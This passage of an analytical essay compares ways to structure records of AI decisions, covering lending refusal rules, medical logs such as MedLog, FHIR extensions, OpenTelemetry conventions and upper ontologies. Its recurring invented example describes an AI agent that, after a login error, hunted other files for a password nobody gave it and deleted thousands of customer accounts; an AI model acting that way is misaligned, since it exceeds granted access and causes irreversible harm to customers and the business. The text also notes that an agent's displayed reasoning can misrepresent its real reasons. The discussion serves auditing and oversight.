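Which factors count depends on how the lender reached its decision:

- If a scoring model refused the application, the reasons must be factors that the model scored.
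- If the application passed the model and a person then refused it, the reasons must be factors that the person reviewed, even if the model had also considered them.
- If the score fell in a grey band between approval and refusal, and a person then refused the application, the reasons must come from both stages.
- If one fact triggers an automatic refusal, such as a bankruptcy, the lender must disclose that fact.

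The invented loan falls under the first of these rules, because 580 was below the pass mark and the officer only let the refusal stand. Suppose instead that the bank treated scores from 570 to 620 as a grey band and the officer refused the loan after assessing the applicant's job history. The ten-field record could show "hybrid" logic, "refused" and no override in both cases. A regulator could not tell from it whether the applicant should have been told about the job history.

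The rule also excludes the reasons that would be easiest to share between sectors. According to *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide for lenders from the trade association America's Credit Unions, it is not enough for a lender to cite a missed passing score or its internal standards or policies. A list of reasons shared by every domain could easily include "score below threshold", which would be true of both the loan and the scan. But that reason would be legally insufficient in lending, and it would not help a hospital reviewer understand why the program missed the clot.

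A field that satisfies this rule may still not suit the bank's other overseers. The CFPB considers giving an applicant more than four reasons unlikely to help them, but an auditor who suspects the model treats some neighbourhoods unfairly may want to see every factor, including those that barely changed the score.

### The context a clinical review needs

Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose MedLog, a schema for medicine that creates a record each time a person or system uses an AI model. The record has nine core fields: a header with times and identifiers, the model, the user, the target (usually a patient), the inputs, internal artifacts such as a reasoning trace, the outputs, the outcomes, and any feedback from users. Outcomes and feedback can arrive later, and some fields are optional.

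The University Hospital of Bern used MedLog for about three months to monitor BEACON, a model that warns intensive care staff when a patient's circulation or breathing may be about to fail. The log collected 223,840 records from 212 patients. Clinicians had complained of frequent alarms just after patients arrived, and the records showed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour. These early alarms were about as common for patients who stayed stable as for those who later got worse. The hospital stopped sending doctors alerts from that hour.

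The records also exposed a fault that staff at the bedside could not see. BEACON's estimate of a patient's risk fell as the last laboratory results aged from less than 2 hours to more than 22, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. A patient could therefore look safer because nobody had taken blood recently.

To find this fault, the researchers needed to know the time of each patient's last laboratory measurement and what happened to the patient afterwards, but the ten-field record includes neither. Two patients with the same low score would have the same record, even if one score came from fresh results and the other from results a day old. Someone reviewing the missed blood clot would similarly want to know whether the program had any information besides the image when it gave the score of 0.12, and whether that information was up to date.

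This is stronger evidence than a comparison of field lists because MedLog ran in a working hospital, although its designers also tested it. But it does not clearly favour a medical schema over a general one, because little about the nine fields is medical. Noori and colleagues modelled MedLog on syslog, a general format for recording events on computers, and they allow the target to be an insurance claim. A bank could enter the applicant as the target and the age of the car as an input. Only the outcome would be hard to record, since a bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

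Deciding what goes in the fields takes medical knowledge. A general schema can have fields for inputs and their times, but someone who knows intensive care has to realise that the age of a blood test matters and make sure the log includes it.

### Whether questions really differ by domain

The interaction problem concerns tasks, which do not correspond neatly to domains. Bylander and Chandrasekaran expected diagnosis to have much in common across fields and to differ from design within the same field. Bowker and Star's examples also suggest that differences arise within a domain, since the doctors and administrators who disagreed about codes all worked in medicine.

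MedLog's pilots also show how varied one domain can be. Besides the intensive care model, Noori and colleagues monitored one that predicts whether patients will turn up for appointments. Its predictions got worse during severe weather, so a reviewer of that model needs to know about snowstorms. That information is of little use for interpreting a patient's risk of circulatory failure.

In US lending, two laws require notices about the same refusal. *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, in the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook, explains that they have different purposes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires specific reasons for a refusal and is meant to make lending decisions more transparent. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) deals with information from outside sources, such as credit reports. Under the FCRA, a lender that used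 a credit score must disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. The lender needs a separate set of reasons for the ECOA. According to the CFPB, listing the score factors does not satisfy that law, because they are not necessarily the lender's reasons for refusing the loan.

The FCRA also applies to decisions about insurance and jobs, so whether an outside report contributed to a decision is a legal question in at least three sectors. All of them could use the same field to record it.

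So the argument supports a separate schema for each kind of question overseers ask. Domains are a reasonable stand-in where each has its own laws and regulators, as lending does, because these largely determine the questions. Domains work less well for the agent that deleted the accounts, because companies in any sector can use the same agent. A schema for car rental firms would not capture what went wrong, but one for agents in any sector might have the fields an investigator needs.

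### Replies from supporters of a common schema

An overseer in any domain may want to know when a system made a decision, what the result was, whether a person changed it and whether anyone has altered the record since. The table supports this, and separate schemas that named these fields differently would create work for no benefit. This is a reason to share those fields, but not the whole schema, because the applicant who wants to know about the car and the radiologist who wants to know about the cough need other fields.

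Bowker and Star's work offers some support for sharing more than that. They describe classifications as boundary objects, which several communities share but use for different needs. A boundary object is loosely structured in common use, and each community structures it more tightly for its own work. This suggests that different purposes don't always require entirely separate schemas, but also that the shared part has to stay loose, which makes it less useful for comparing a bank's AI decisions with a hospital's.

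Another reply is to put every domain's fields into one large schema. This loses nothing under the formal test. If two decisions have the same record in the large schema, they also have the same values in the fields taken from the lending schema, so any question that could be answered from the lending schema can still be answered. Bylander and Chandrasekaran similarly concede that a single program can have rules for both diagnosis and prediction, as long as its designers have both tasks in mind from the start.

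A single schema that included every sector's fields would be long. If 30 sectors each needed 20 fields of their own in addition to ten shared ones, the schema would have 610 fields, and every record would leave 580 of them blank. Bowker and Star note that a form with 20,000 categories is practically unusable for data entry. Software can skip irrelevant fields more easily than a clerk can, so length alone would not make the schema unworkable. The bigger problem is that a bank's record and a hospital's would still share only ten fields, and an overseer would need to know lending to read one and medicine to read the other. The designers would also have to revise the schema whenever any of the 30 sectors changed its rules.

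A free-text field avoids the long list, since a loan officer, a doctor and an agent's owner can each write down whatever matters. Whether the record answers a question then depends on what the writer includes. "The car is 14 years old and the account was opened in March" gives the applicant something to dispute, but "criteria not met" would also be a valid entry. A regulator could require writers to cover certain points, such as the main factors in a refusal, but those points would again differ between a bank and a hospital.

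Free text also leaves sorting and counting to the reader. Language models can now do much of this work, so the objection is weaker than it would have been in the 1980s. However, they still cannot recover a detail that nobody wrote down, such as the age of a car.

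## Two intermediate proposals: a common core with additions, or the full record kept for later

If bank and hospital records have only ten fields in common, standards bodies could standardise those ten and let each sector add its own. Alternatively, organisations could store everything about a decision and choose which fields to extract only when someone asks a question. Both proposals start from the fact that no designer can foresee every question.

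### How FHIR combines a core with additions

FHIR, HL7's current standard for exchanging health data, is a well-developed example of a common core. HL7 had already tried two other approaches. Version 2 of its older standard let hospitals add their own sections, called Z-segments, which caused well-known problems. In version 3, HL7 tried to put everything known into the standard itself. According to Health Intersections' *FHIR Extensions* (2012), a blog post by one of FHIR's designers, the resulting specifications took a lot of time and money to write and implement.

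FHIR starts with base resources, each a standard record for one kind of thing, such as a patient or an order for a scan. The designers add an element to a resource only if about 80% of existing systems implement it. According to Health Intersections' *#FHIR and confusion about the 80/20 rule* (2014), this rule of thumb helps committees refuse requests for things that only one country or project needs. FHIR aims to cover everything users need, with the less common parts in extensions, though people often take the rule to mean that it covers 80% of those needs.

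A FHIR extension has a web address and usually a value. Under the rules in HL7's *Extensibility*, the address identifies a published definition, and the value comes with its type, such as a date or a code. Software can therefore store an extension and pass it on without having seen the definition. In HL7's example, one organization adds citizenship to a patient record and another adds a passport number. Software should ignore extensions it doesn't recognize, but keep them if it can.

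Some additions, called modifier extensions, are dangerous to ignore because they change the meaning of the data they are attached to. HL7 describes a hospital system that records instructions *not* to take a drug by adding a modifier to an ordinary prescription. Software that ignored the modifier would read the record as an instruction to take the drug. A program that finds an unfamiliar modifier in data it needs must reject the record, have a person check it, or take another precaution such as passing on a warning.

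Profiles then adapt the standard to a country or a particular use. HL7 Vietnam's *FHIR Profiles, Extensions, and Implementation Guides* describes a patient profile that requires a national identity number, sets the country to Vietnam, and adds fields such as ethnicity and occupation. A record that follows this profile is still valid under the base standard, so a foreign hospital's software can read the shared part. Profiles can also build on one another. NHS Digital's *Requirements for profiling FHIR resources* sets out three levels for England: the international base, England-wide profiles, and profiles for a single system or domain.

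The core is hard to change once other people depend on it. HL7 was voting on release 6 of FHIR in August 2026, and its *R6 Ballot (2nd Full Ballot)* explains that no later version may break the parts this vote settles. A badly chosen field could remain in a core for decades, which is a good reason to keep the core small.

The 80% rule would be difficult to apply to AI decisions because it relies on what existing systems already do, and few decision records are in use. The result would also depend on which systems someone counted. A field for the reason a scan was ordered might pass in a survey of hospitals but would certainly fail in a survey of all sectors.

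### The chest scan as a core and extensions

HL7 is writing a guide, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, to marking health data that AI helped produce. One draft requires only a label showing that AI had some influence on the record. The model's name and version, the prompt, the input data and any human review are optional, so the draft warns readers not to conclude from missing details that AI was not involved. For the scan with the blood clot, a reviewer would be sure to learn that AI had influenced the record, but not which program ranked the scan or whether anyone checked the ranking.

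A larger core is possible. Suppose regulators agreed on five fields for every sector, and a health regulator added three extensions for scans. The record might look like this:

| Part | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Decision ID | a unique code |
| Core | System | queue-ranking program, version 2.1 |
| Core | Time of decision | 6 May, 15:40 |
| Core | Outcome | not urgent |
| Core | Result changed by a person | no |
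| Extension | Reason for the order | cough |
| Extension | Priority chosen by the doctor | none given |
| Extension | First opened by a radiologist | 9 May, 14:10 |

A data protection authority whose software supports only the core can still count the decision, identify the program and calculate how often people changed its results. If the extensions follow FHIR's rules, the software can also display "9 May, 14:10" as a time, and an official can look up what that time refers to. The software cannot calculate how long the scan waited, because it has no instruction to subtract one time from the other. The health regulator's software has that instruction and calculates a wait of 70.5 hours.

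The original order left the priority blank, so a hospital's software could fill it with "routine". The entry "none given" avoids this. FHIR has an extension for stating why a value is missing, and forbids inventing a value just to satisfy a compulsory field.

The record might also need a modifier. If the hospital was only testing the program and radiologists never saw its rankings, "not urgent" would have had no effect on the patient. An authority that ignored an ordinary extension marked "test only" would count the ranking as a real decision. A modifier would force the authority's software to stop or warn someone. Designers of a core for AI decisions would have to decide which additions should be modifiers, and they could easily miss some.

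### The same design in AI monitoring

The OpenTelemetry conventions for monitoring AI software also have a small compulsory part. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires each record of a call to a model to include the type of operation and the provider. It also requires the name of the requested model, if available, and recommends recording the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). It leaves out prompts and responses unless the user chooses to record them.

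This default matters a great deal for agents. Greptime (2026), a vendor's guide, notes that ordinary monitoring formats cover web requests and database calls but have nothing for running an agent, so the AI conventions add new types of operation. When an agent uses a tool, the record must include the type of operation and should include the tool's name, but the command the agent gave the tool is optional. A default record of the customer account deletions could therefore show that the agent used a command line at a certain time, but not that it deleted anything. In the invented case the log lists every command, so the company must have turned this option on or kept a separate log.

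Companies can add their own fields. OpenTelemetry's *Naming* advises them to look for an existing name first and to propose a new one to the project if others could use it. A field specific to one company should start with that company's domain name in reverse, as in `com.acme.shopname`. This prevents two companies from using the same name for different things, but a reader still has to find out what the name means.

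Other schemas for AI records also allow additions. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* lets firms add fields under their own prefixes, which a bank could use to record how many points the applicant lost because of the car's age. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), one of the drafts submitted to the IETF in 2026, is more permissive and lets a company add a field with any name and any content to the top level of a record. That is convenient for whoever writes the record, but a reader may have no definition of the field to look up.

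### The objection that additions split the standard

If every bank and hospital adds its own fields, the shared fields may contain little useful information. HL7 concedes that local extensions hinder data exchange and that its rules can make the problem easier to manage but cannot solve it.

This is hard to prevent, and OpenTelemetry's own advice conflicts. Its naming rules recommend the company's name as a prefix, but *How to Name Your Span Attributes*, a post on the project's blog, tells developers never to put the company's name first. With company prefixes, `com.firstbank.vehicle_age` and `com.secondbank.vehicle_age` look like different fields even if they mean the same thing. Without prefixes, both banks might use `vehicle.age`, and the fields would look identical even if one bank counts from the year of manufacture and the other from the first registration.

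The core can also change. OpenTelemetry renamed the field `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, and it tells makers of existing monitoring software not to switch to newer conventions by default, so overseers could receive both names for some time. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June and had made no official release from it by 21 August.

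Supporters can reply that the differences exist whether or not a standard has a place for them. If a bank cannot add a field for the car's age, its staff will put the age in a comment or misuse a field meant for something else. According to the blog post, misuse is worse than a custom field, because software that relies on the standard meaning will misinterpret the data. An extension is at least labeled as separate from the core. HL7 also expects extensions to cause less trouble when a whole region or country shares them. A lending regulator could publish one extension for the factors behind a refusal and require every bank to use it.

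This reply is convincing where a regulator can impose extensions and knows enough to write them. It is weaker for software agents, which work in many sectors and often have no such regulator. Without one, companies' habits will determine how much of the standard remains shared.

### Structuring on demand

Structuring on demand, the other proposal, means leaving most of the fields open until someone has a question.

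In the deletion case, the company would save the employee's instruction, every message and command, and the results the agent received. Suppose an investigator later wants to know how often the company's agents use passwords that nobody gave them. The investigator defines a field, "source of password", with the values "given by the user", "found by the agent" and "unclear". Two people fill it in for 50 stored sessions, and a language model fills it in for the other 1,950. The investigator also runs the model on the first 50 to see how often it agrees with the people, since models may make systematic errors. If an insurer later asks whether the agents requested confirmation before deleting data, someone can define another field and fill it in from the same sessions.

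A bank's scoring model produces no transcript, but the bank can keep the application, the model and the comparison data. A regulator could then use the same method at every bank to find the main reason for a refusal, instead of comparing reasons that the banks calculated differently.

Records of what agents do have attracted particular interest because agents act directly on other systems. In an international agenda for AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Birkholz and colleagues want companies to be able to compare what an agent did with what it was allowed to do. One of their examples is an agent that is only allowed to read files but uses its tools to change a live system.

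Their format divides a session into six types of entries: user messages, the model's messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning, and system events. Entries can have timestamps and links to earlier entries, and a digital signature reveals later changes. Developers could translate different agents' transcripts into this format and search them with the same tools. This version was only a draft, due to expire in August 2026.

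So even a full record needs some kind of schema. The fields in this one describe who or what produced each entry and leave open what the decision was and why the agent made it, so they would fit an agent in a bank as well as one in a hospital. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, however, describes a competing format for agents that leaves out the agent's reasoning to keep its records deterministic.

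Stored transcripts are also useful for evaluations, in which someone scores a model's responses. OpenTelemetry has common fields for the name of the measure, the score, a label such as "pass", and a written explanation. A reader who has only these fields must trust the evaluator's judgement. If the company also keeps the prompt and response, the reader can score the response again or apply a measure that did not exist at the time.

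### The objections to keeping everything

If a hypothetical company ran 10,000 agent sessions a day, full transcripts of 2 megabytes each would take up about 7.3 terabytes a year, compared with 73 gigabytes for short records of 20 kilobytes each. Most companies could afford either amount, but the cost would be more serious for a payment network or a hospital that kept extra copies of its scans. An earlier draft of HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* calls the most complete level of recording very verbose and suggests that it may not be justified after a model's initial use.

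Personal data is a harder problem. If the agent listed the 4,000 accounts before deleting them, the transcript contains the customers' names and addresses. Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping agent records for at least 12 months, but note that companies must balance this against the duty to store no more personal data than necessary. OpenTelemetry leaves out prompts and responses by default because of storage costs, regulation and the need to control who can read them.

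For systems in regular use, OpenTelemetry suggests storing sensitive content separately and putting a reference to it in the ordinary record. Most staff could then see that an agent had used a tool, but only an investigator could open the transcript. This combines a small core with a full record and answers much of the privacy objection. However, the reference is useless once the company has deleted the transcript, and OpenTelemetry has not yet documented a common way to write references.

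A full record also omits anything nobody captured, such as a symptom the patient mentioned but the doctor left out of the order. Even a complete transcript may misrepresent an agent's reasons. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the reasoning an agent displays can differ from the reasoning that produced its actions.

Supporters can reply that a short record loses these details and many others. This is mostly right, but a schema can also make people record things they otherwise would not. If a form requires the loan officer to state whether they read the application, the bank gets an answer that may not be in any computer log. The answer could be false, but an auditor can challenge it. Keeping the full record still requires deciding which questions to ask people at the time.

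Structuring the record on demand also leaves much of the work to whoever asks the question. A regulator can do that work for one serious incident, but a rejected loan applicant probably can't. Language models reduce the work, but someone has to check the models. Bengio and colleagues warn that when AI developers use AI to oversee other AI, people may struggle to verify the oversight.

### Four factual questions

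Which of the four positions is best depends largely on four questions that evidence can help answer.

1. Do general categories carry meaning? A single schema needs fields such as "outcome" and "human override" to mean roughly the same thing in a bank and a hospital. A common core needs this too, but for fewer fields. If the meanings differ too much, little more than times and identifiers will be worth sharing, and separate schemas or full records become more attractive.
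2. Do people code the same case in the same way? If two loan officers choose different reasons for identical refusals, counts of those reasons will be unreliable. Keeping the full record does not avoid this problem, because someone still has to choose the codes eventually, but it allows another person to repeat the coding.
3. Do extensions stay readable to people who did not write them? A common core with additions depends on this more than the other proposals do. If each firm invents its own extensions and few others can interpret them, the result could be worse than a separate schema for each sector, since banks would at least share a lending schema.
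4. Do the organisations that report decisions fill in the fields informatively? A bank could enter "criteria not met" for every refusal. Separate schemas can require more specific reasons, but a bank that wants to reveal little may still choose the vaguest one allowed. A company can similarly hand over a full record after configuring its software to capture very little.

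## What universal ontologies achieved

Since the 1980s, the builders of upper ontologies have tried to define general categories that work in every subject. Nobody has got everyone to use the same definitions, but the record suggests that when people do agree on them, the categories can carry some meaning between domains, mainly about times, participants and parts.

### How an upper ontology links databases

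Domain experts place their own terms beneath the general categories of an upper ontology. A bank could declare that a credit refusal is a kind of process, and a hospital could declare the same of a radiology queue ranking. If the upper ontology requires every process to have a time and a participant, a program can search for every process in May that involved a particular person. The search would find both the refusal and the ranking without any rules specific to credit or radiology.

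The rules can also expose mistakes. In many upper ontologies, nothing can be both an object and a process. If the bank's database uses the same identifier for a refusal and the paper letter announcing it, a reasoning program will find a contradiction.

The builders of universal ontologies expected them to save a lot of work. Niles and Pease (2001) wrote in *Towards a Standard Upper Ontology* that the owners of an existing database would need to map it "just once" to the common ontology, and could then exchange data, "to some degree", with everyone else who had done so. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, hoped that software could work out what a field called "INC" meant in an unfamiliar database.

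### Cyc and its separate contexts

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give computers the common sense that people rarely write down, such as the fact that you have to be awake to eat. He called it a "universal schema" and suggested it as a standard ontology for the web and electronic commerce. By 1995, his team had put about 100 person-years into it and written roughly a million general statements by hand, using about 100,000 concepts.

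*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) puts the work on Cyc at 2,000 person-years over four decades. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) puts the cost at $200 million for about 30 million statements, or nearly $7 each. Larger teams generally got less done in total than smaller ones.

At first, the team stripped statements of their context as far as possible and put them all into one pool. But most everyday statements are true only under certain assumptions. For example, you can usually see people's noses, but not in total darkness. So the team began assigning each statement to one or more contexts, called microtheories, each with its own assumptions. Microtheories may contradict one another. Cyc can name several Jedi in its Star Wars context and answer that there are none in its real-world context. It also has several models of time, each in its own microtheory.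 Cyc had hundreds of lasting contexts in 1995 and about 10,000 named ones by 2023.

Anyone who moves a statement from one context to another must state any assumptions behind it that the new context doesn't share. For example, a hospital's context might include the statement that a scan ranked as not urgent can wait. A regulator who imports that statement must add that radiologists were using the ranking program and not just testing it. Cyc's language can express that assumption, but someone who knows the hospital has to supply it.

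The team also gave up the assumption that knowledge should be stored in a single form, which Lenat and Marcus call a "trap". A logic that could express anything people say was too slow to reason with, so the team stored statements in several forms and wrote more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs. The general-purpose program timed out on over a million queries in a row, and the team eventually switched it off. People can still write every statement in one language, but Cyc's practical work depends on forms made for particular tasks, much as Bylander and Chandrasekaran would have predicted.

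Cyc did not become the common layer of the web. MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005) describes a company of about 55 people that sold services to pay for its research. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that the company was working with banks, and that Cyc had flagged a possible case of insider dealing after an organisational chart showed that two people once sat next to each other. The rule it applied, that people who sit together know each other, is not specific to banking, so this is a small example of general knowledge working in a specialised domain.

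Liu judges Cyc as an attempt to build human-level intelligence and concludes that it failed. A system could fall far short of that goal and still be good at joining databases.

### The attempt to agree on one standard

Niles and Pease considered Cyc unsuitable as a public standard, partly because its owner had released only a small part of it. They worked with a group at the IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards. In December 2000, the IEEE approved the group's project to produce a free upper ontology of 1,000 to 2,500 terms, with about ten defining statements for each.

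Niles and Pease proposed the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO), which combined existing ontologies that anyone could use without a licence. Some were easy to merge. For example, one theory might start from "part of" and another from "overlaps", but each notion can be defined using the other, so translating between them loses nothing. Other cases required judgement. Niles and Pease dropped "mediating entity", a philosopher's term for anything that brings two other things into a relationship, because they could not justify it to engineers.

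Processes were among the hardest things to classify. Niles and Pease found so few existing classifications of processes that they adapted a classification of more than 3,000 English verbs. This suggests that decision records, which are largely about processes, will also be hard to fit into one schema.

The clearest disagreement was over how things last through time. On one view, a person is wholly present at every moment, while a meeting unfolds in stages. On the other, people have stages too, so objects and processes are not fundamentally different. *IEEE standard upper ontology* (Pease and Niles, 2002) illustrates the problem with a man called Joe who loses an arm. If Joe is wholly present both before and after the loss, the earlier and later Joe are identical and should have the same properties, but only the earlier one has both arms. The view that people have stages avoids this puzzle,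 though many find it unnatural. SUMO separates objects from processes because its builders wanted to include theories that already did so.

By early 2002, the group's 170 subscribers had exchanged more than 6,000 emails but had not chosen between SUMO and a rival proposal, a theory of how different ontologies relate to one another.

No upper ontology has since become the standard for every field. SUMO found some users and has a chapter in IEEE's *Standard Ontologies for Robotics and Automation* (2015), but the IEEE made that standard inactive in March 2026. The IEEE's newer project, *Standard for Requirements for a Mid-Level Ontology and Extensions*, dates from 2022. It is less ambitious, because a mid-level ontology has terms that several domains use and sits beneath an upper ontology that others have written. James Schoening chairs the IEEE group, as he did in 2000.

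### Basic Formal Ontology and DOLCE

Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) has only a few dozen categories. It divides everything into continuants, which last through time, such as a patient, and occurrents, which unfold in time, such as an operation. Specialised terms belong in other ontologies, because BFO's developers hold that every science should be described in its own terms.

*Comparing Information Exchange Standard and Basic Formal Ontology Design Patterns* (Bailey, Beverley and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 700 ontologies built on BFO, including ones for infectious diseases and plant development. In biomedicine, BFO is the top level of the OBO Foundry, a family of ontologies designed to work together. Some of the people who made the count also develop BFO. The count shows that many groups found the categories usable, but not how often anyone successfully combined data from two of these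 ontologies.

BFO was the first upper ontology to become an international standard, as part 2 of ISO/IEC 21838. *Semantic Data for Humanities and Social Sciences (SDHSS)* (2024) lists two other ontologies in the same standard, DOLCE and TUpper. Two firms could both follow the standard but choose different ontologies, and they would then need a mapping between the two.

In February 2024, data officers from the US Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies adopted BFO as a baseline standard, as Gambini (2024) reported for the University at Buffalo, where BFO's leading developer works. They also adopted the Common Core Ontologies, eleven ontologies that add more specific terms such as "agent" and "artifact". BFO's general categories were evidently not enough even for one country's security agencies. The DoD/IC Ontology Working Group (2024), which coordinates this work, listed among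 its topics how to reconcile the Common Core with another core ontology for defence intelligence. The adoption is a sign of confidence in BFO, but it isn't evidence that data sharing has improved.

DOLCE, the Descriptive Ontology for Linguistic and Cognitive Engineering, aims to make explicit the concepts that people already use in language and social life (Borgo, Ferrario and colleagues, 2023, *DOLCE*), whereas BFO's developers want to represent reality itself. Borgo and colleagues accept that these concepts may change. In one of their examples, the legal rules for marriage change, but the same social concept of marriage continues. DOLCE has stayed stable for 20 years, and people have used it in law, medicine and robotics.

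### What kind of thing a decision is

Neither BFO nor DOLCE has a category for decisions, so anyone describing one must first define the term. In the invented case of the refused car loan, "the decision" could mean any of four things. The table shows one reasonable way to classify them, using the Common Core for terms that BFO lacks.

| Meaning | In the loan case | BFO and Common Core | DOLCE |
|---|---|---|---|
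| Event | The model scores the application and the officer lets the refusal stand | Process | Event |
| Mental state | The officer's judgement that the refusal is right | Disposition of the officer | Mental object |
| Document | The content of the refusal letter | Information content, which can have many copies | Social object, with the paper letter as a physical object |
| Commitment | The bank's position that it will not lend, unless it reverses the refusal | Closest to a role of the bank | Social object |

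These meanings lead to different counts. Suppose the model scored the application on 4 May but the letter went out on 2 June. A regulator counting May's refusals would include this one if the bank records events, but not if it records letters. If the bank then reverses the refusal on appeal, its commitment ends, but the event in May still happened. For the scan with the blood clot, there is no mental state to record unless we accept that the ranking program made a judgement.

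With either ontology, a bank can record all four and link them, so the bank and the regulator don't have to agree on which one is the real decision. A single "time of decision" field hides the problem, because two banks can correctly enter different dates.

The two ontologies also make different oversight questions easy to answer. Both work well for the order of events. In DOLCE, sitting is a state because two stretches of sitting add up to sitting, while a refusal is an event because two refusals do not add up to one refusal. By this test, the three days the scan went unread are a state, and the ranking is an event. A BFO user could record the same delay as the interval between two processes.

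Responsibility is more awkward to represent in BFO. A role, such as reviewer, must belong to something that exists independently, such as a person or an organisation. A computer program cannot have a role because it is a pattern that can exist in many copies, so the role of ranking scans would have to go to the hospital or the computer running the program. In DOLCE, a role is a concept that can apply to nearly anything, so the program could have that role. Overseers might prefer BFO's restriction if it leads designers to name the hospital, but a record that names the computer would not help them.

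An applicant who contests a car loan refusal may ask whether the bank would have lent money for a newer car. BFO covers only things that actually exist, so a designer using it would have to store a description of that approval, which never happened. DOLCE's logic also covers possible things, so a designer using it could record the approval itself as an event that never took place.

An auditor might also want to record that the loan officer's review was careless. In DOLCE, events can have qualities, so "careless" can describe the review directly. In BFO, only continuants have qualities, so the auditor would have to attach the carelessness to the officer, which is a different claim, or put it in a separate statement about the review.

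Both ontologies can record why an agent acted by linking its action to a plan. Borgo and colleagues describe a man who walks towards the station, turns round and goes home, and they treat this as a series of events that carry out two plans. An investigator could describe the agent that deleted the customer accounts in the same way. Up to the login error, it was carrying out the employee's instruction to clear out test accounts. Its search for a password in other files arguably belonged to another plan. In the Common Core, a plan is information and needs a carrier, such as a file, so an investigator who thinks the agent had a second plan would have to identify where it was stored. That requirement is useful because the agent's own explanation is weak evidence.

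However, neither ontology has terms for recording whether the car's age counted for more than the short time with a bank account, so the bank needs terms from lending.

### Whether one set of categories is feasible

In the IEEE group, supporters of a single ontology argued that several would be harder to maintain and use. They also pointed out that nobody had given an example of engineers needing two contradictory theories. Some thought even the dispute about how things last through time would never cause a contradiction in a real application. Their opponents replied that several ways to model the world are equally valid, and that people who hold one view will not use an ontology based on another.

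The opponents' prediction about use has held up well. The UK Ministry of Defence uses the Information Exchange Standard (IES), which represents people as having stages in time. Its American counterpart has adopted the Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), which does not. Both are in use, and each suits its users.

Supporters can still reply that a mapping between ontologies removes the need to choose one. Bailey and colleagues tried this on a few police scenarios and found plausible matches. IES represents a man called John Doe as a single item, while BFO uses five linked items: the man, his history, the region of space and time it fills, and the separate regions of space and of time. The two versions hold much the same information, so a program could in principle convert one into the other. But Bailey and colleagues have not yet proved that any of the matches are exact, and they warn that this may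 be impossible in some cases, for example because IES includes merely possible things. Their results are encouraging for data exchange, but each pair of ontologies needs its own expert work, which a universal ontology was supposed to avoid.

The argument that records depend on their purpose applies to general categories too. Cyc's microtheories partly answer it by letting people who disagree about the facts use the same vocabulary and keep their contradictory statements in separate contexts. But the reader has to know which context a statement comes from. A regulator who received "not urgent" from 200 hospitals, each with its own context, would have to check up to 200 sets of assumptions behind that one term.

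General categories may also be too general to help. A loan refusal, a chest scan and a software crash are all processes. Gambini reports that Barry Smith, who leads the work on BFO, answers this kind of objection with an example from the Airbus A380. Engineers working on separate sections of the fuselage represented holes differently in their design software, so the wiring was a few millimetres too short, and the correction cost $6 billion. A hole is a very general concept, so the example does show that confusion about basic categories can be expensive. But those engineers were all building one aircraft, so they needed a definition shared across that project, even if hospitals used a different one.

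### Why no ontology became universal

Upper ontologies have done best in communities that already had reasons to cooperate. For example, biomedical researchers wanted to combine their data, and the OBO Foundry gave them common definitions and rules for adding new definitions.

Universal ontologies have also helped find errors. Borgo and colleagues report that researchers used a simplified version of DOLCE to identify and fix millions of inconsistencies in DBpedia, a large database of facts taken from Wikipedia. Lenat described a prototype that could spot employees whose records showed them starting work before they were born. Such checks work even if only the database's owner accepts the categories. An authority could run similar checks on decision records to find, for instance, a refusal dated before the application.

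The builders did not achieve universal adoption, and the causes differ from one ontology to another. Cost explains a lot about Cyc, but little about BFO, DOLCE or SUMO, which are much smaller and free to use. Incentives probably mattered more for these three, because an organisation has to pay for a mapping immediately but benefits only once others have made theirs. Borgo and colleagues also admit that there is no wide agreement on how upper ontologies help at each stage of a design.

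Rivalry also helped keep the ontologies separate. The IEEE group's main philosophical dispute was over whether to distinguish objects from processes. SUMO, BFO and DOLCE all do, so that dispute can't explain why these three didn't merge. They differ on other points, such as whether events can have qualities, but their developers might have settled more of these differences if they had needed a common product.

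Cyc is the best evidence that the idea was also at fault. One company controlled it for decades, so its developers did not need to persuade rivals or outside users, yet they still gave up on a single consistent body of knowledge. A detailed description of the world that suits every purpose was therefore probably impossible at any budget. Agreement on a few dozen general categories looks more achievable, especially if a government requires it. A bank and a hospital could then share definitions of an event, a role and a document when they record AI decisions, but not a list of reasons.

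## Whether the same case is recorded in the same way: the evidence from clinical terminologies

Even if a bank and a hospital adopted the same list of reasons, their staff would have to apply it in the same way. Medical researchers have measured this kind of consistency by having several people code the same material independently. When using the clinical terminology SNOMED CT, the coders have usually agreed completely on about half of the items or fewer.

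### How SNOMED CT differs from ICD

SNOMED CT consists of concepts, descriptions and relationships (SNOMED International, *SNOMED CT Basics*). A concept is a clinical meaning with its own code. Descriptions are the terms for that meaning, so a doctor who types "heart attack" and one who types "myocardial infarction" arrive at the same code. *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT* (Miñarro-Giménez, Martínez-Costa and colleagues, 2018) puts the number of codes at about 300,000.

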